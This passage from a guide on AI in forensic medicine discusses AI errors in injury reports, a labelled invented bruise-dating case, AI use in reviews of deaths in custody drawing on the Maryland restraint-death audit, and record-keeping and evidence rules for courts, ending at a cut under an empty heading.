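Software can now produce a clinical note from the audio of a consultation, or a report from an examiner's notes. In *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* (Hudon, 2026), a forensic psychiatrist accepts AI for transcription, indexing and chronologies but finds too little evidence to let it shape opinions or judgements of credibility. He calls this "AI around the report rather than AI writing the report". He is writing about psychiatric reports, but the same division suits injury reports.

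The error rates that Hudon collects come from clinical documents, and invented content has fallen more than omissions. In the test of emergency summaries described earlier, GPT-4 invented something in 42 percent of its summaries and left out something relevant in 47 percent. In a 2026 evaluation of a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2 of 100 summaries contained invented content and 25 had omissions. The tasks differed, so the figures do not measure progress precisely, and both models now have successors. In one comparison of discharge summaries, doctors invented slightly more than GPT-4 Turbo did, but the model left out about twice as much.

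A model trained on thousands of examination notes may invent a routine finding such as "chest clear" because such notes usually include it. In an injury report, an invented "no tenderness over the ribs" could undermine a patient who is later found to have a fracture.

Negatives need particular care because a single word can reverse the meaning of the evidence. "She did not lose consciousness" and "she did lose consciousness" describe very different assaults. The examiner should compare every "no", "not" and "denies" in the draft with the recording or her notes, and then check those sources for negatives that the draft has dropped. "No injuries to the back" is acceptable only if the examiner looked at the back. If she didn't look, or the patient preferred not to undress, she has to say so in the report.

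An AI-drafted record of an interview with a child should also include the interviewer's questions. The *Istanbul Protocol* (2022) recommends letting a child answer "I do not know" and building on what the child has already said instead of relying on closed questions. "He said the man hit him" could mean that the child volunteered this or that he nodded when an adult suggested it, and a court may treat the two very differently. If the draft changes "I don't know" to "no", a reviewer can detect the error only by checking the recording.

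Hudon cites professional ethics guidance that requires experts to separate verified from unverified information. AI drafts can easily blur the two, because the software writes everything in the same confident style. Each statement in an injury report should come from one of four sources: the examiner's observation, a named person's account, a named document, or a tool's output. For example, "Bruise on the left cheek; Ms A says her brother punched her" separates the observation from the account, whereas "Bruise from a punch" combines them. Linking each statement to the recording makes checking faster, although citations for wrong answers often persuaded doctors in the dermatology experiment described earlier.

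### Consent and the chance to correct the record

Physicians for Human Rights advises that a person must consent to photographs and to how the examiner will store and use them. AI raises a further question of consent because the pictures or recording may go to an outside company. A patient might agree to be examined and photographed but refuse the upload, and the clinician should then be able to continue without the software. Hudon points out that putting identifiable material into a public AI service can breach the confidentiality the expert has promised.

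Detention makes it harder to consent freely. The *Istanbul Protocol* advises against using interpreters who work for the place of detention, because the authorities may question the interpreters afterwards. A note-taking app that runs on the prison's account raises the same concern. If a prison officer can open the transcript, handwritten notes may be safer for the detainee.

The *Istanbul Protocol* asks clinicians to consider any wish a child has to keep something from a parent. Before using a drafting tool, the clinician should therefore check whether it sends visit summaries to the family's account.

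Before signing, the examiner should go through the account with the patient, with an independent interpreter if needed. The patient can correct what the draft says she said. If she disagrees with a clinical finding, the examiner should look again and, if they still disagree with each other, record both views. The examiner must date each correction and keep the earlier version on file. The record should also identify any mistakes the software made. If the software wrote "Tuesday" when the patient said "Thursday", and the final report gives only the right day, a defence lawyer who obtains the first draft could accuse her of changing her story.

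### A bruise that software dates to "two days"

This case is invented, but the study behind the tool is real. On 18 June a woman tells a clinician that her partner hit her with a broom handle on 9 June. He has told the police that she fell against the stair rail on 16 June, while he was at work. The clinician finds two parallel lines of bruising, 9 cm long, with paler skin between them, on the back of the woman's left upper arm. She photographs the arm with a ruler and colour chart and writes her own description. Then she opens a bruise-dating tool, which displays "2 days" and, beneath it, "97% accurate".

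If she copies that into the report, she supports the partner's version, so she looks up where the number comes from. The tool uses a network like the one Tirado and Mauricio (2020) built in *Bruise dating using deep learning*. That network sorts bruises into seven categories, including "few hours to 2 d", so the tool displayed a range as a single date. The 97 percent is an average over all the test photographs, not the probability that this bruise is two days old.

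In the test, the network made the kind of error that would matter here. It correctly labelled all 22 photographs of bruises up to two days old, but it gave the same label to about two of the 56 photographs (4 percent) of bruises aged 7 to 12 days, a range that includes a nine-day-old bruise like the one the patient describes. So roughly one in 12 of the photographs with this label showed a bruise at least a week old.

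The error rate could be much higher on a new patient. The 2,140 photographs came from only 11 volunteers with 18 paintball bruises between them, and each volunteer was supposed to take five pictures a day. Tirado and Mauricio did not keep all the pictures of a bruise together when they separated the test set from the training set, so a test picture could be nearly identical to a training picture. All the volunteers were healthy adults with mid-range skin tones. Bruises on the two with the darkest skin were no longer visible after the fifth day, while bruises on the two with the lightest skin were visible up to day 30. The pictures of old bruises therefore came disproportionately from lighter skin, and the network may have learned to use skin colour as a clue to a bruise's age.

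A more basic objection is that, according to the UN manual, the colour of a bruise does not help to establish its age, and nobody can determine that colour accurately from an image. A larger collection of photographs might address some of the criticisms of the network, but a clinician would need strong new evidence before disregarding the manual's advice.

The pattern tells her more than the colour. Parallel lines can appear when a rod-shaped object strikes the skin, as the manual notes of truncheons and canes. A broom handle fits, but so might a stair rail. She chooses "highly consistent with" because she can think of few other causes, and she writes:

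"There are two tender, parallel lines of bruising, 9 cm long, on the back of the left upper arm. I cannot determine the age of this bruise from its appearance, so my opinion concerns only how the injury arose. The bruise is highly consistent with a blow from a broom handle, as Ms A describes. A fall against a rail is a possible alternative."

She keeps the tool's output on file, because deleting a result that favours the other side would be worse than explaining why she gave it no weight. Her drafting software has used the output to begin the report with "Patient presents with a two-day-old bruise", and she deletes that sentence.

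The clinician then asks the patient whether anyone photographed the arm earlier. The patient sent her sister a picture on 10 June, and the original is still on her phone. If that picture shows the same two lines, it is much better evidence of the date than any estimate from colour, though the clinician should note in the report that the date comes from the phone and that she has not verified it. Without such a picture, she would have to leave the date open, even if the tool had estimated "7 to 12 days" and supported the patient's account.

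## Using AI in reviews of deaths in custody

When someone dies in custody, the police force or prison that held them usually controls the scene, the video and the first written account, and may also have caused the death. Reviewers therefore start with evidence that an interested party gathered, and an AI summary of this evidence will have the same omissions.

The main evidence on reviews of deaths in custody comes from a forensic audit in Maryland, in which outside pathologists re-examined deaths that followed restraint. The audit tested human rulings, so its lessons for AI are inferences.

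### Why the reviewer has to be independent

The Minnesota Protocol, the United Nations' manual on investigating potentially unlawful deaths, covers deaths in custody. It requires investigators to be independent of any suspected perpetrator and of the unit, institution or agency that person belongs to. Under the protocol, the authorities should also let the family take part.

The National Academies give practical reasons for this independence. Prison staff may not know how to protect the scene of a death, and security rules can delay outside investigators. Staff may also withhold information that implicates them or prison conditions. Weyrauch, who investigated the Montana prison death, said he might have considered its cause and manner differently if the prison had not supplied video.

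Pathologists face pressure too. In surveys of NAME members, more than 70 percent of respondents said that someone had pressed them to change their findings, and that many had suffered for resisting. A sheriff who is also the coroner has an even more direct conflict of interest, because he may have to certify a death in his own jail.

An AI tool can undermine a reviewer's independence even if she works for a separate office. If the prison uploads the documents, it decides what the software processes. If it writes the instructions, it can ask for a summary that covers the detainee's drug use but not how staff restrained him. A review conducted this way would fail the independence condition in the five-part test described earlier.

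The supplier may also have an interest in the outcome. Axon sells stun guns and body-worn cameras to police forces. In 2007, when it was called TASER International, it gave away copies of a book promoting excited delirium, a diagnosis that NAME no longer endorses. This does not show that Axon's current software is biased, but a reviewer examining a death after a stun-gun shock should not rely on a summary from the weapon's manufacturer without checking the evidence herself.

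### The Maryland audit

David Fowler, Maryland's former chief medical examiner, testified for the defence in the George Floyd case. After the trial, more than 450 medical experts signed a letter asking Maryland to review the deaths in custody that his office had investigated. The state appointed a team of pathologists and social scientists to design an audit, and the Maryland Office of the Attorney General (2025) published the results.

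The designers began with a list of 1,313 deaths in custody between 2003 and 2019. They searched it for terms associated with restraint, obtained 139 full files, and kept 87 cases in which someone had collapsed or died unexpectedly during or soon after restraint. Police had restrained the person in 68 of these cases, and someone else, such as a security guard or a relative, had done so in the other 19.

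Before anyone reviewed the files, the designers removed the original cause and manner of death but kept the pathologist's factual observations. They also removed the dead person's race and any details that might reveal it, including hair and eye colour. They put autopsy photographs in a separate file because they showed skin colour.

The state hired 12 forensic pathologists, seven from the United States and five from other countries, with an average of 14 years' experience. They reviewed each case in five steps:

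1. Staff randomly assigned three reviewers to the case, at least one of them American and at least one from abroad.
2. Each reviewer read the file alone and recorded a cause and manner of death.
3. Each then opened the photographs and could change either answer.
4. If the three disagreed on the manner, they met online for half an hour to try to reach agreement, though they did not have to.
5. Staff revealed the original ruling, and each reviewer judged whether it was reasonable.

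The reviewers' agreed manner of death differed from the original in 44 of the 87 cases. In 36 of those, they unanimously found homicide where the medical examiner's office had not.

| Original ruling | Reviewers: homicide | Accident | Natural | Undetermined | No agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Accident | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Natural | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
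| Undetermined | 29 | 6 | 0 | 13 | 11 | 59 |
| Total | 48 | 11 | 1 | 14 | 13 | 87 |

Reviewers upheld all 12 of the office's homicide rulings and concluded that 36 more deaths were homicides. The office had called most of those 36 undetermined, a ruling that can end an investigation without anyone having to claim that the death was natural.

In 42 cases, the original cause of death included delirium or agitation, often as "excited delirium". The office had ruled one of these deaths a homicide, while the reviewers judged 25 of them to be homicides.

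The office and the reviewers also disagreed more often about some groups than others. Among the 48 deaths that reviewers called homicides, the office had ruled otherwise in 27 of 32 deaths of Black people and 9 of 16 deaths of White people. It had done so in 30 of 35 cases of police restraint and 6 of 13 cases of restraint by others. These differences are consistent with bias, but the audit's designers caution that they have several possible explanations and do not prove intent.

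### Objections to the audit

The 87 deaths were not a random sample of the office's work, and the reviewers saw no cases from elsewhere, so the results cannot show whether Maryland's rulings were worse than those of other states. The National Academies note that this is the only audit of its type and that one man's testimony prompted it, so the rate of disagreement may not be typical, but they still consider the findings a serious concern. A stronger test would mix in files from another state without telling the reviewers which state each file came from.

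The reviewers probably knew whose work they were checking, because the application form asked about ties to the Maryland office. They could also tell when police had applied the restraint, since the designers could not hide this without hiding medical facts. A reviewer who expected a cover-up might have been more inclined to call a death a homicide. However, the reviewers found homicide less often when police had restrained the person (35 of 68 deaths) than when others had (13 of 19), so there is little sign of a general bias against the police.

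Discussion may also have produced some of the agreement. The three reviewers independently gave the same manner of death in only 38 cases. Of the 36 new homicide findings, 21 were unanimous from the start and 15 became unanimous only after a meeting, where one reviewer may have given way to the other two. If only the 21 are counted, new homicide findings still make up 24 percent of the 87 cases, rather than 41 percent.

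The most sympathetic defence of the original examiners is that they knew less, since the designers acknowledge that some of the key research on the danger of holding people face down appeared after 2019. But in its 2002 guide to manner of death, NAME already told examiners to ask whether the person would have died "but for" the injury or restraint. If the person would have lived, the death is not natural, even if they had a weak heart. The later research is therefore a better reason not to blame individual doctors than to leave their rulings unchanged.

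The same guide warns that a disputed manner of death often has no right answer. One of the reviewers found homicide in 31 percent of cases and another in 82 percent, though they saw different cases. Once they knew the original rulings, at least two of the three reviewers called them unreasonable in 30 of the 36 disputed homicides. In the other six, most reviewers would have ruled differently but did not consider the original ruling unreasonable.

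According to an article on the website of the police union FOP Lodge 4, Maryland's association of state prosecutors would take no position on the conclusions until it finished its own investigation. NAME had declined an invitation to put a representative on the design team.

### What the case reviews have reported

Governor Wes Moore ordered the attorney general to examine the disputed deaths and decide whether any warranted a new criminal investigation. The attorney general's office took on 41 cases: 36 in which all three reviewers had found homicide and five in which two of the three had.

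Progress was slow at first. According to the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *First Annual Report on OCME Audit Case Reviews* (2025), all 41 cases were still under review that December. Nine of the 13 local prosecutors' offices had sent complete files, and one had not replied. Some offices could not find complete files for the older deaths, and the reviews had no dedicated funding.

The Maryland attorney general's office began to release its findings in August 2026. The Daily Record's *MD AG releasing findings on police-restraint deaths under medical examiner* (2026) describes the first case, that of Mary Croker, who stopped breathing in 2010 after officers handcuffed her and put her on her stomach. The office found too little evidence to reopen the case. It reached the same conclusion in the cases of Tawon Boyd (CBS News, *Maryland AG's office declines to reopen Tawon Boyd case*)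 and Yekuna McDonald (WGMD, *Audit Case Review Concluded in 2012 Death of Yekuna McDonald*).

These decisions do not contradict the pathologists, because a ruling of homicide does not establish that a crime was committed. The prosecutors asked whether they could prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, in some cases more than ten years later.

The medical examiner's office had not changed the cause or manner of death on any of the 41 death certificates by July 2026, according to the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Office of the Attorney General Announces Process for Notifying Families* (2026). Families can petition for a correction under a state law described in Forensic Magazine's *Audit*. Until a petition succeeds, anyone who downloads Maryland's records to train a model will get the original rulings.

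### Why past rulings make poor training data

In 36 of the 87 cases (41 percent), the reviewers unanimously classified the death as a homicide but the original ruling did not. A model that reproduced the original rulings perfectly would differ from the reviewers in all 36 cases, yet its measured accuracy would be 100 percent if the developer tested it against those rulings.

A better model could score much worse against the death certificates. If it matched the reviewers in all 74 cases where they reached agreement, it would match the certificates in only 30, or 41 percent. A developer who compared the two scores would discard it. Even a program that always answered "undetermined" would match 59 of the 87 certificates, or 68 percent.

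Sickle cell trait, like excited delirium, is a discredited explanation for deaths that appears in these records. The trait is inherited, usually harmless, and more common in people of African ancestry. The National Academies cite a *New York Times* investigation which found that, since the late 1990s, medical examiners, police and their defenders had cited the trait as a factor in at least 46 deaths of Black people in custody. About two-thirds of these people had been forcefully restrained, pepper-sprayed or shocked with stun guns. The American Society of Hematology said in 2025 that listing the trait as contributing to a death is an error. A model trained on the older certificates could learn to offer it as an explanation mainly when the dead person was Black.

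Deleting the race field would not solve this. The designers of Maryland's review also had to remove hair and eye colour, and they covered the whole race field so that no one could infer race from the size of the blacked-out box. If a pathologist can infer race from such details, a model trained on thousands of files probably can too.

Developers are already training software on official rulings for other kinds of death. In *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports*, Gupta, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained language models on 9,263 investigators' reports to flag suspected overdoses before the final ruling. The team included staff of New York City's medical examiner's office. Their best model agreed with the official certification in 85 percent of test cases, compared with 74 percent for an older system based on expert rules.

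This use makes sense in public health, where officials want to detect a rise in overdoses within days instead of months. In a review of deaths in custody, the same labels could mislead. Maryland's medical examiner attributed Boyd's death to the drugs known as bath salts and ruled it an accident, while all three reviewers called it a homicide. A model trained on certificates like his could classify a similar death as an overdose and be scored as correct.

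Replacing the original rulings with the reviewers' would only partly help. The reviewers disagreed in 13 cases, so a developer should keep all three opinions rather than merge them into one label. A developer could not do this with Maryland's own records. Staff record who attended the medical examiner's case conferences but not who disagreed, said Stephanie Dean, a doctor answering questions about the conferences, according to minutes published by the Maryland Governor's Office of Crime Prevention and Policy.

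New labels also cannot restore missing evidence, and a model cannot learn the effect of a detail that nobody recorded. In 75 of the 87 files, at least one reviewer found too little information about how long the restraint had lasted, and in 33 all three reviewers did.

### Timelines and transcripts

AI can help produce the records in a case file before anyone reviews it. In 2024 Axon launched Draft One, which writes a first draft of a police report from the audio of an officer's body-worn camera. Draft One is a documented use of AI in policing, and the overdose model is one in death investigation, but neither is an example of AI used to review a death in custody. The uses below are therefore possibilities, and the examples from Maryland show what could go wrong with them.

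A language model could build a timeline by extracting times from radio logs, statements, medical notes and video. This is tedious work, and a good timeline would answer the question that the Maryland files often left open. But the sources' clocks may disagree. Suppose the radio log records a man face down at 21:14 and body-camera footage shows him going still at 21:19, so the timeline shows five minutes of restraint. If the camera's clock is three minutes behind the radio log's, he actually went still at 21:22, after eight minutes. To check this, the reviewer has to find an event that both sources captured, such as a radio call, and compare the two times.

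The software may also treat an officer's estimate as a measurement. If an officer says "We held him briefly", a model asked to fill every row might add a duration the officer never gave. Each entry should show whether it comes from a recording, a log or someone's memory, and the reviewer should open the source for every entry between the first physical contact and the collapse.

Transcribing body-camera footage loses information. A microphone on an officer's chest picks up the officer best, so the transcript may include the officer's "stop resisting" but miss a muffled "I can't breathe" from the person being restrained. A transcript also does not show physical positions, such as where anyone's knee was. It may leave out silences too, although the moment when a struggling man goes silent could be the most important one on the recording.

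One recording can appear in the file as several pieces of evidence. If software drafts the police report from a camera's audio, and an LLM later compares that report with a transcript of the same audio, the report and transcript will agree. A reviewer could easily mistake this agreement for corroboration. She should ask how the police wrote each report, and count documents that derive from one recording as one source.

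For a death during arrest, the reviewer needs to watch the original video from every camera, with sound and at normal speed, from the first contact until an ambulance crew or hospital takes over. Prison video is harder to review because there can be much more of it. The man in Montana was in prison for two and a half days, which is 60 hours of video for each camera that covered him. Software that skips to movement would shorten the review, but it could also skip a man lying still because he was dying. According to the National Academies, he was reportedly in his normal state 20 minutes before staff found him unresponsive. A reviewer can watch those 20 minutes in full, along with every use of force or restraint, and use software to search the rest.

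Many older cases have no video to transcribe. Only two of the 87 Maryland files contained any, partly because many of the deaths came before body cameras were common, according to The Baltimore Banner. In a newer case, the reviewer should ask about missing video first. Fluent AI summaries of the officers' statements could make the reviewer less likely to notice that it is missing.

### Searches and summaries

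A search tool can find a relevant page among thousands, but a failed search is weak evidence that the page does not exist. One Maryland reviewer noticed what seemed to be a mention of video in a handwritten note, but could not tell whether the original examiner had watched the video. A search for "video" would have missed the note if the software could not read the handwriting. A description of the restraint as "torso on torso" puzzled another reviewer. A search for "weight on back" might miss that phrase, although the two could describe the same thing.

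Summaries are riskier because the software selects what to include. In one 2007 case, an officer said that they had been on top of the man's back, and the other officers did not mention it. A summary of what most witnesses agreed on would omit that statement, the most important in the file. In a 2018 case, one statement described the man as handcuffed and another did not. A reviewer needs to see both versions, with the name of the person who gave each, because a summary that includes only one settles a disputed fact before the reviewer can consider it.

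Boyd's death shows how much can depend on whose account the software uses. CBS News reports that the investigative file describes a struggle of about five minutes, after which officers used their weight to keep Boyd on the ground. Medics gave him a sedative, and investigators said he was breathing, appeared to have a pulse and had calmed down. His fiancée said that one officer had an arm around Boyd's neck, that Boyd repeatedly said he could not breathe, and that he was unconscious when they lifted him onto the stretcher.

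"Calmed down" and "unconscious" may describe the same man at nearly the same moment. An LLM given only the police file could write that he became calm after medication, and the file would support that statement. The reviewer would then be trying to explain the death of a man who was apparently recovering when the restraint ended. She has to read the medics' own notes and the fiancée's full statement before accepting either description.

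Several Maryland reviewers made a similar point about human summaries. One asked for interviews with the people involved, "not an investigator's opinion of what they are being told". An AI summary of an investigator's summary would put the reviewer one step further from the witness.

The reviewer also needs the autopsy photographs, because a summary of the autopsy report leaves out whatever the report left out. In some cases, reviewers saw injuries in the photographs that the report did not mention. But the photographs and video changed a reviewer's opinion on manner of death in only 9 of 255 reviews. Reviewers usually based that opinion on the written file, which makes it more important to read the file itself and not just a summary.

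Quoting the original sentences is safer than paraphrasing them, but it also loses information. Gupta and colleagues' software extracted sentences relevant to an overdose, such as mentions of injection equipment. Their best-performing model was 79 percent accurate when it predicted from these extracts alone and 85 percent accurate when it also had the full report. A person who reads only the extracts may also miss something, though the study did not test that.

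An LLM may be more useful for finding gaps in a file than for describing the death. It could check whether a new file states how long the restraint lasted, what position the person was in, who was on top of him and when he stopped responding. If the tool doesn't find one of these details, an investigator can check the file and then ask the witnesses while they still remember. The tool's errors would do limited harm. A false alarm would take a few minutes to check, and the reviewer could still find gaps the tool missed, as long as nobody treated its list as complete.

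### Choosing which deaths to review

Software could also sort hundreds of deaths and select the ones that need an outside review. A sorting error is especially hard to discover, because nobody opens the files that the software leaves out.

Maryland's records show how misleading the official wording can be. The original cause of death mentioned restraint in 40 of the 87 cases. Searching for "asphyxia" and "police arrest" as well would have found seven more. The other 40 causes of death contained none of these terms, even though all of these people had collapsed or died during or soon after restraint. A tool that sorted by cause of death would have missed nearly half of the cases, and it would have selected fewer cases from offices that more thoroughly avoided mentioning restraint.

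Death certificates may not record that the person was in custody. The standard US certificate has no box for this, though many people have proposed one. Official lists can also be incomplete, and the Maryland designers found three more possible cases in public databases kept by journalists and campaigners.

A language model that read the full investigation file could do better than a keyword search, because it might recognise "officers assisted him to the ground" as restraint. The office should set it to flag too many deaths rather than too few, and have a person read a random sample of those it doesn't flag. The sample has to be large to be reassuring. The Maryland search excluded 1,171 of the 1,313 deaths. If someone read 100 of those at random and found no restraint deaths, about 3 percent of the 1,171, or 35 deaths, could still have involved restraint.

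Some deaths should be reviewed without being sorted first. In Ontario, according to the National Academies, an expert committee must review every death in custody that involved a physical altercation with correctional staff, and every death in which police used force. An AI tool could add to the cases that must be reviewed, but it should not be able to remove any.

### A review with separate readers

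The untested procedure below adapts the Maryland procedure for a review that uses AI. It adds a step for the AI output and involves the family's expert from the start.

1. An office independent of the detaining authority collects the evidence and lists what it has and what is missing. The family's expert gets the list and can ask for more.
2. Staff remove the original cause and manner of death, and hide the person's race for the first reading.
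3. Three readers, at least one of them from another jurisdiction, study the original files and video separately. Each records a cause, a manner, an estimate of how long the restraint lasted, and any doubts.
4. Each reader then opens the AI output alone. Anyone who changes an answer notes the page or the moment in the video that justified the change.
5. The readers discuss the case. The record keeps their first opinions and any remaining disagreement.
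6. Staff reveal the original ruling, and the readers say whether it was reasonable.

The order follows sequential unmasking, which the section on autopsies describes. The order matters more here because a summary can introduce the detaining authority's account into all three reviewers' readings at once. In Maryland, at least one of the three reviewers initially disagreed with the others in 49 of the 87 cases. If a shared summary had removed that disagreement, the result would have been less reliable, even though the reviewers' agreement would have made it look more reliable.

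Readers will sometimes need software before step 4, because nobody can study 60 hours of video unaided. They could use it to find material but not to interpret it. At step 3, for example, they could search for every clip in which an officer enters the cell, but a software description of what the officer did should wait. Finding material still involves some interpretation, because the software selects which clips to return, so the readers should also watch the fixed periods in full.

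The family's expert should have the same access as the readers, including the original video and the AI output. The expert should also be able to run new searches, because searches about drug use and breathing will return different pages from the same file. If only someone who works for the state can run searches, the family has to trust the state's choice of what to search for.

Maryland involves families later than this. Under the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's process, a family receives the preliminary result and has 30 days to send in more material, but can examine the investigative file only once the review is complete. Prosecutors may have good reasons to protect a file while charges are still possible, but relatives then have to respond to the preliminary result before they can see the evidence for it. If an expert bound by confidentiality could see the file earlier, they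 might be able to point out a missing witness in time without compromising the investigation.

Outside experts find serious errors. The Autopsy Initiative offers free second autopsies to families after a death in custody. By February 2025 it had reviewed 20 cases, and the second autopsy gave a different cause of death in every one. In one case, the first pathologist attributed the death to dehydration and pneumonia, and the second found manual strangulation. These families had reason to be suspicious, so the cases are weak evidence of the usual error rate. NAME cautions that second autopsies are not necessarily neutral, so the family's expert should contribute evidence and arguments but not serve as one of the three readers.

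Having three people read each case is expensive. Maryland's 87 cases required 261 readings. A rural county with one death in custody every few years could not maintain its own panel, but several counties or states could share one. Ontario's expert committee serves the whole province and reviewed 21 cases in the year to March 2022. A county that cannot afford three readers could start with two and call in a third when they disagree. Using an AI summary in place of the second reader would save money, but the county would lose the person most likely to notice what the summary had left out.

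## Recording and disclosing AI use for the court

The Maryland audit reopened deaths from as far back as 2003, and the files often lacked the information the reviewers needed. When a pathologist uses AI, a later reviewer also needs to know what the software received, what it produced and whether it changed her mind. If she does not record this at the time, the information may no longer exist when a court asks for it.

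Courts have started to rule on experts' use of AI, but mostly in civil and family cases. Applying those rulings to cases of death or injury is an inference.

### What another expert needs

Weightmans advises healthcare providers to check whether they could reconstruct an AI tool's role months or even years after a death, including which version was running. A forensic office needs to be able to do the same, and should record at least eight things:

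| What to record | What a later expert can do with it |
|---|---|
| Tool and exact version | Look up its test results and known faults |
| Inputs, and what was left out | See whether the tool had the toxicology or only the police account |
| Prompt or settings | Judge whether the question steered the answer |
| Raw output from every run | Compare it with what reached the report |
| Independent first finding | Separate the pathologist's view from the software's |
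| Final finding | See what changed |
| Reason for any change | Check the evidence behind it |
| Who could accept or reject the output | Know whom to question |

The raw output is the easiest item to lose. An LLM usually selects each word partly at random from the most likely candidates, so the same prompt can produce a different draft the next day. The supplier may also have withdrawn the model by the time of a trial.

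The record needs to include every run, because a pathologist who asks an AI for a cause of death five times and keeps only the draft that agrees with her has created false support for her opinion. It also needs to include the exact wording of the prompt. In *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, Wilbur (2026) reports an example from Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee drafting those rules. Asking an AI to compare a worker's productivity with that of colleagues will produce a materially different result from asking it to compare the worker's *lack* of productivity. Asking "What evidence suggests an overdose?" could distort a death investigation in the same way.

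The specimen below is invented. It records a case in which an AI draft led a pathologist to change her conclusion.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and question | Man, 58, found dead in bed. What caused the death? |
| Tool and version | Opinion-drafting tool 3.2, model build of 4 May 2026 |
| Inputs | 14 documents, 96 pages, listed with their hashes. No scan or scene photographs. Toxicology not yet received. |
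| Prompt and settings | Office template 7, unchanged: "Give the most likely cause and manner of death, with evidence for and against." One run. |
| Independent first finding | 12 November, 11.40. Coronary artery disease, natural, toxicology pending. Doubt: the narrowing is moderate and there is no fresh clot. |
| Raw output | Opened 12 November, 14.05; complete copy saved. Proposes carbon monoxide poisoning, accident. Cites an ambulance note on page 31 about a gas heater in a closed room. Wrongly gives the man's age as 85. |
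| Action taken | Read page 31 for the first time. Ordered a carbon monoxide test on the stored blood. |
| Final finding | 19 November, 10.15. Carbon monoxide poisoning, accident. |
| Reason for change | Carboxyhaemoglobin 54 percent. An engineer found the heater's flue blocked. The draft prompted the test but is not evidence of the cause. |
| Second review | Dr B examined the evidence before seeing the draft or my opinion. Agreed, 18 November. |
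| Authority | Dr A, who signed, could reject the draft without anyone's permission. |

The entry shows that the draft led the pathologist to a page she had not read, but that the blood test established the poisoning. Another laboratory can repeat the test if the sample survives. The entry also shows that she formed her first opinion without reading the ambulance note, and a lawyer may well ask her about that.

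Software could fill in the version, settings and times. The pathologist would still have to write her two findings and the reason for the change, which should take her a few minutes.

### Logs that may disappear after six months

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor how the system is working. Providers (under Article 19) and deployers (under Article 26(6)) must keep any logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Like the other high-risk duties, these do not apply yet.

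Forensic files need to be kept much longer than the Act's six months. Coroners in England and Wales must generally keep the documents from an investigation for at least 15 years. An institute could reasonably read "appropriate to the purpose" as requiring years of storage for a tool used on suspicious deaths, but six months is the only figure the Act gives.

The logs may also omit the information a court most wants. Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, including who verified the match. A log for another system could therefore comply with the Act by recording that software generated a draft at 14.05, without recording the pathologist's first finding or why she abandoned it.

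Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years after placing a system on the market. That documentation is for national authorities, so a defendant would need another legal route to it. None of these duties covers tools outside the high-risk rules, and much post-mortem software may fall outside them. An office would be safer copying the full record into the case file when the pathologist signs, and keeping it as long as the rest of the file.

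### Reliability tests in American courts

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The party calling the expert must show that, more likely than not:

- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury;
- the testimony is based on sufficient facts or data;
- it is the product of reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

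Besides the requirements of Federal Rule of Evidence 702, judges often consider the factors from the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert*: whether anyone has tested the method or published it for peer review, its error rate, the standards that control its use, and whether the field accepts it. A bleed detector with excellent results on hospital patients could meet the rule's third requirement, a reliable method, and fail its fourth, reliable application to the case, if a pathologist used it on a decomposed body.

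Most murder trials take place in state courts, which have their own rules. Many of those rules resemble Rule 702, but courts in some states mainly consider whether the relevant scientific community accepts the method.

The federal *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) confirms that Rule 702 already applies when a testifying expert uses AI to reach her conclusion. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, agrees that the existing rules mostly work for experts, but his abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) identifies a gap for other witnesses. No rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. The same gap could allow a lay coroner to repeat a cause of death given by AI software, although a court might treat this as expert evidence and exclude it.

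The advisory committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The version published in August 2025 would have required "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert to meet the Rule 702 standards. Public comments were mixed, and most commentators thought "machine-generated" too broad. In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule and redrafted it to cover only "artificial intelligence". The redraft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but would let a court rely on other proof in exceptional circumstances. It would also require reasonable notice to the other side.

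Proposed Rule 707 is still a draft, not law. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest date for any version more than three years away. At the committee's panel discussion of the rule in October, speakers struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By November, federal officials were "inching toward mothballing" their work on AI rules, writes Overley (2026) in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

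### Rules in England and Wales

Criminal courts in England and Wales use general rules on expert evidence, chiefly Part 19 of the Criminal Procedure Rules. An expert must give an objective, unbiased opinion within her expertise, explain the range of opinion where there is one, and state who carried out any test she relies on. The side calling her must disclose anything it knows that could reasonably be thought to undermine the reliability of her opinion. The other side can ask to inspect the record of the tests. If software marked a scan, the rules most naturally mean that her report should identify the software and that the other side can ask for its output.

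The Forensic Science Regulator's statutory code adds quality standards for the criminal casework it lists, including standards for validating methods and keeping records. Under the Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021, the code is admissible in evidence, and a court may take a breach into account. A breach does not automatically exclude the forensic evidence. A lawyer examining an old case should use the version of the code in force when the work was done.

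Civil courts may soon have a specific rule on disclosing AI use. In November 2026 the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body, recommended that experts declare any AI use that generates or influences the substance of their reports. Lewis Silkin's *CJC Final Report On AI And Court Documents* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that ordinary witnesses would have to declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of their statements. The recommendations cover civil proceedings, not criminal trials or inquests.

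Coroners are not bound by the strict rules of evidence, so an inquest may consider AI material that a criminal court would exclude. Weightmans wrote in November 2026 that reported coroners' decisions involving AI concerns "seem likely to start appearing". Coroners' decisions therefore still offer little guidance.

### When nobody can explain or repeat the output

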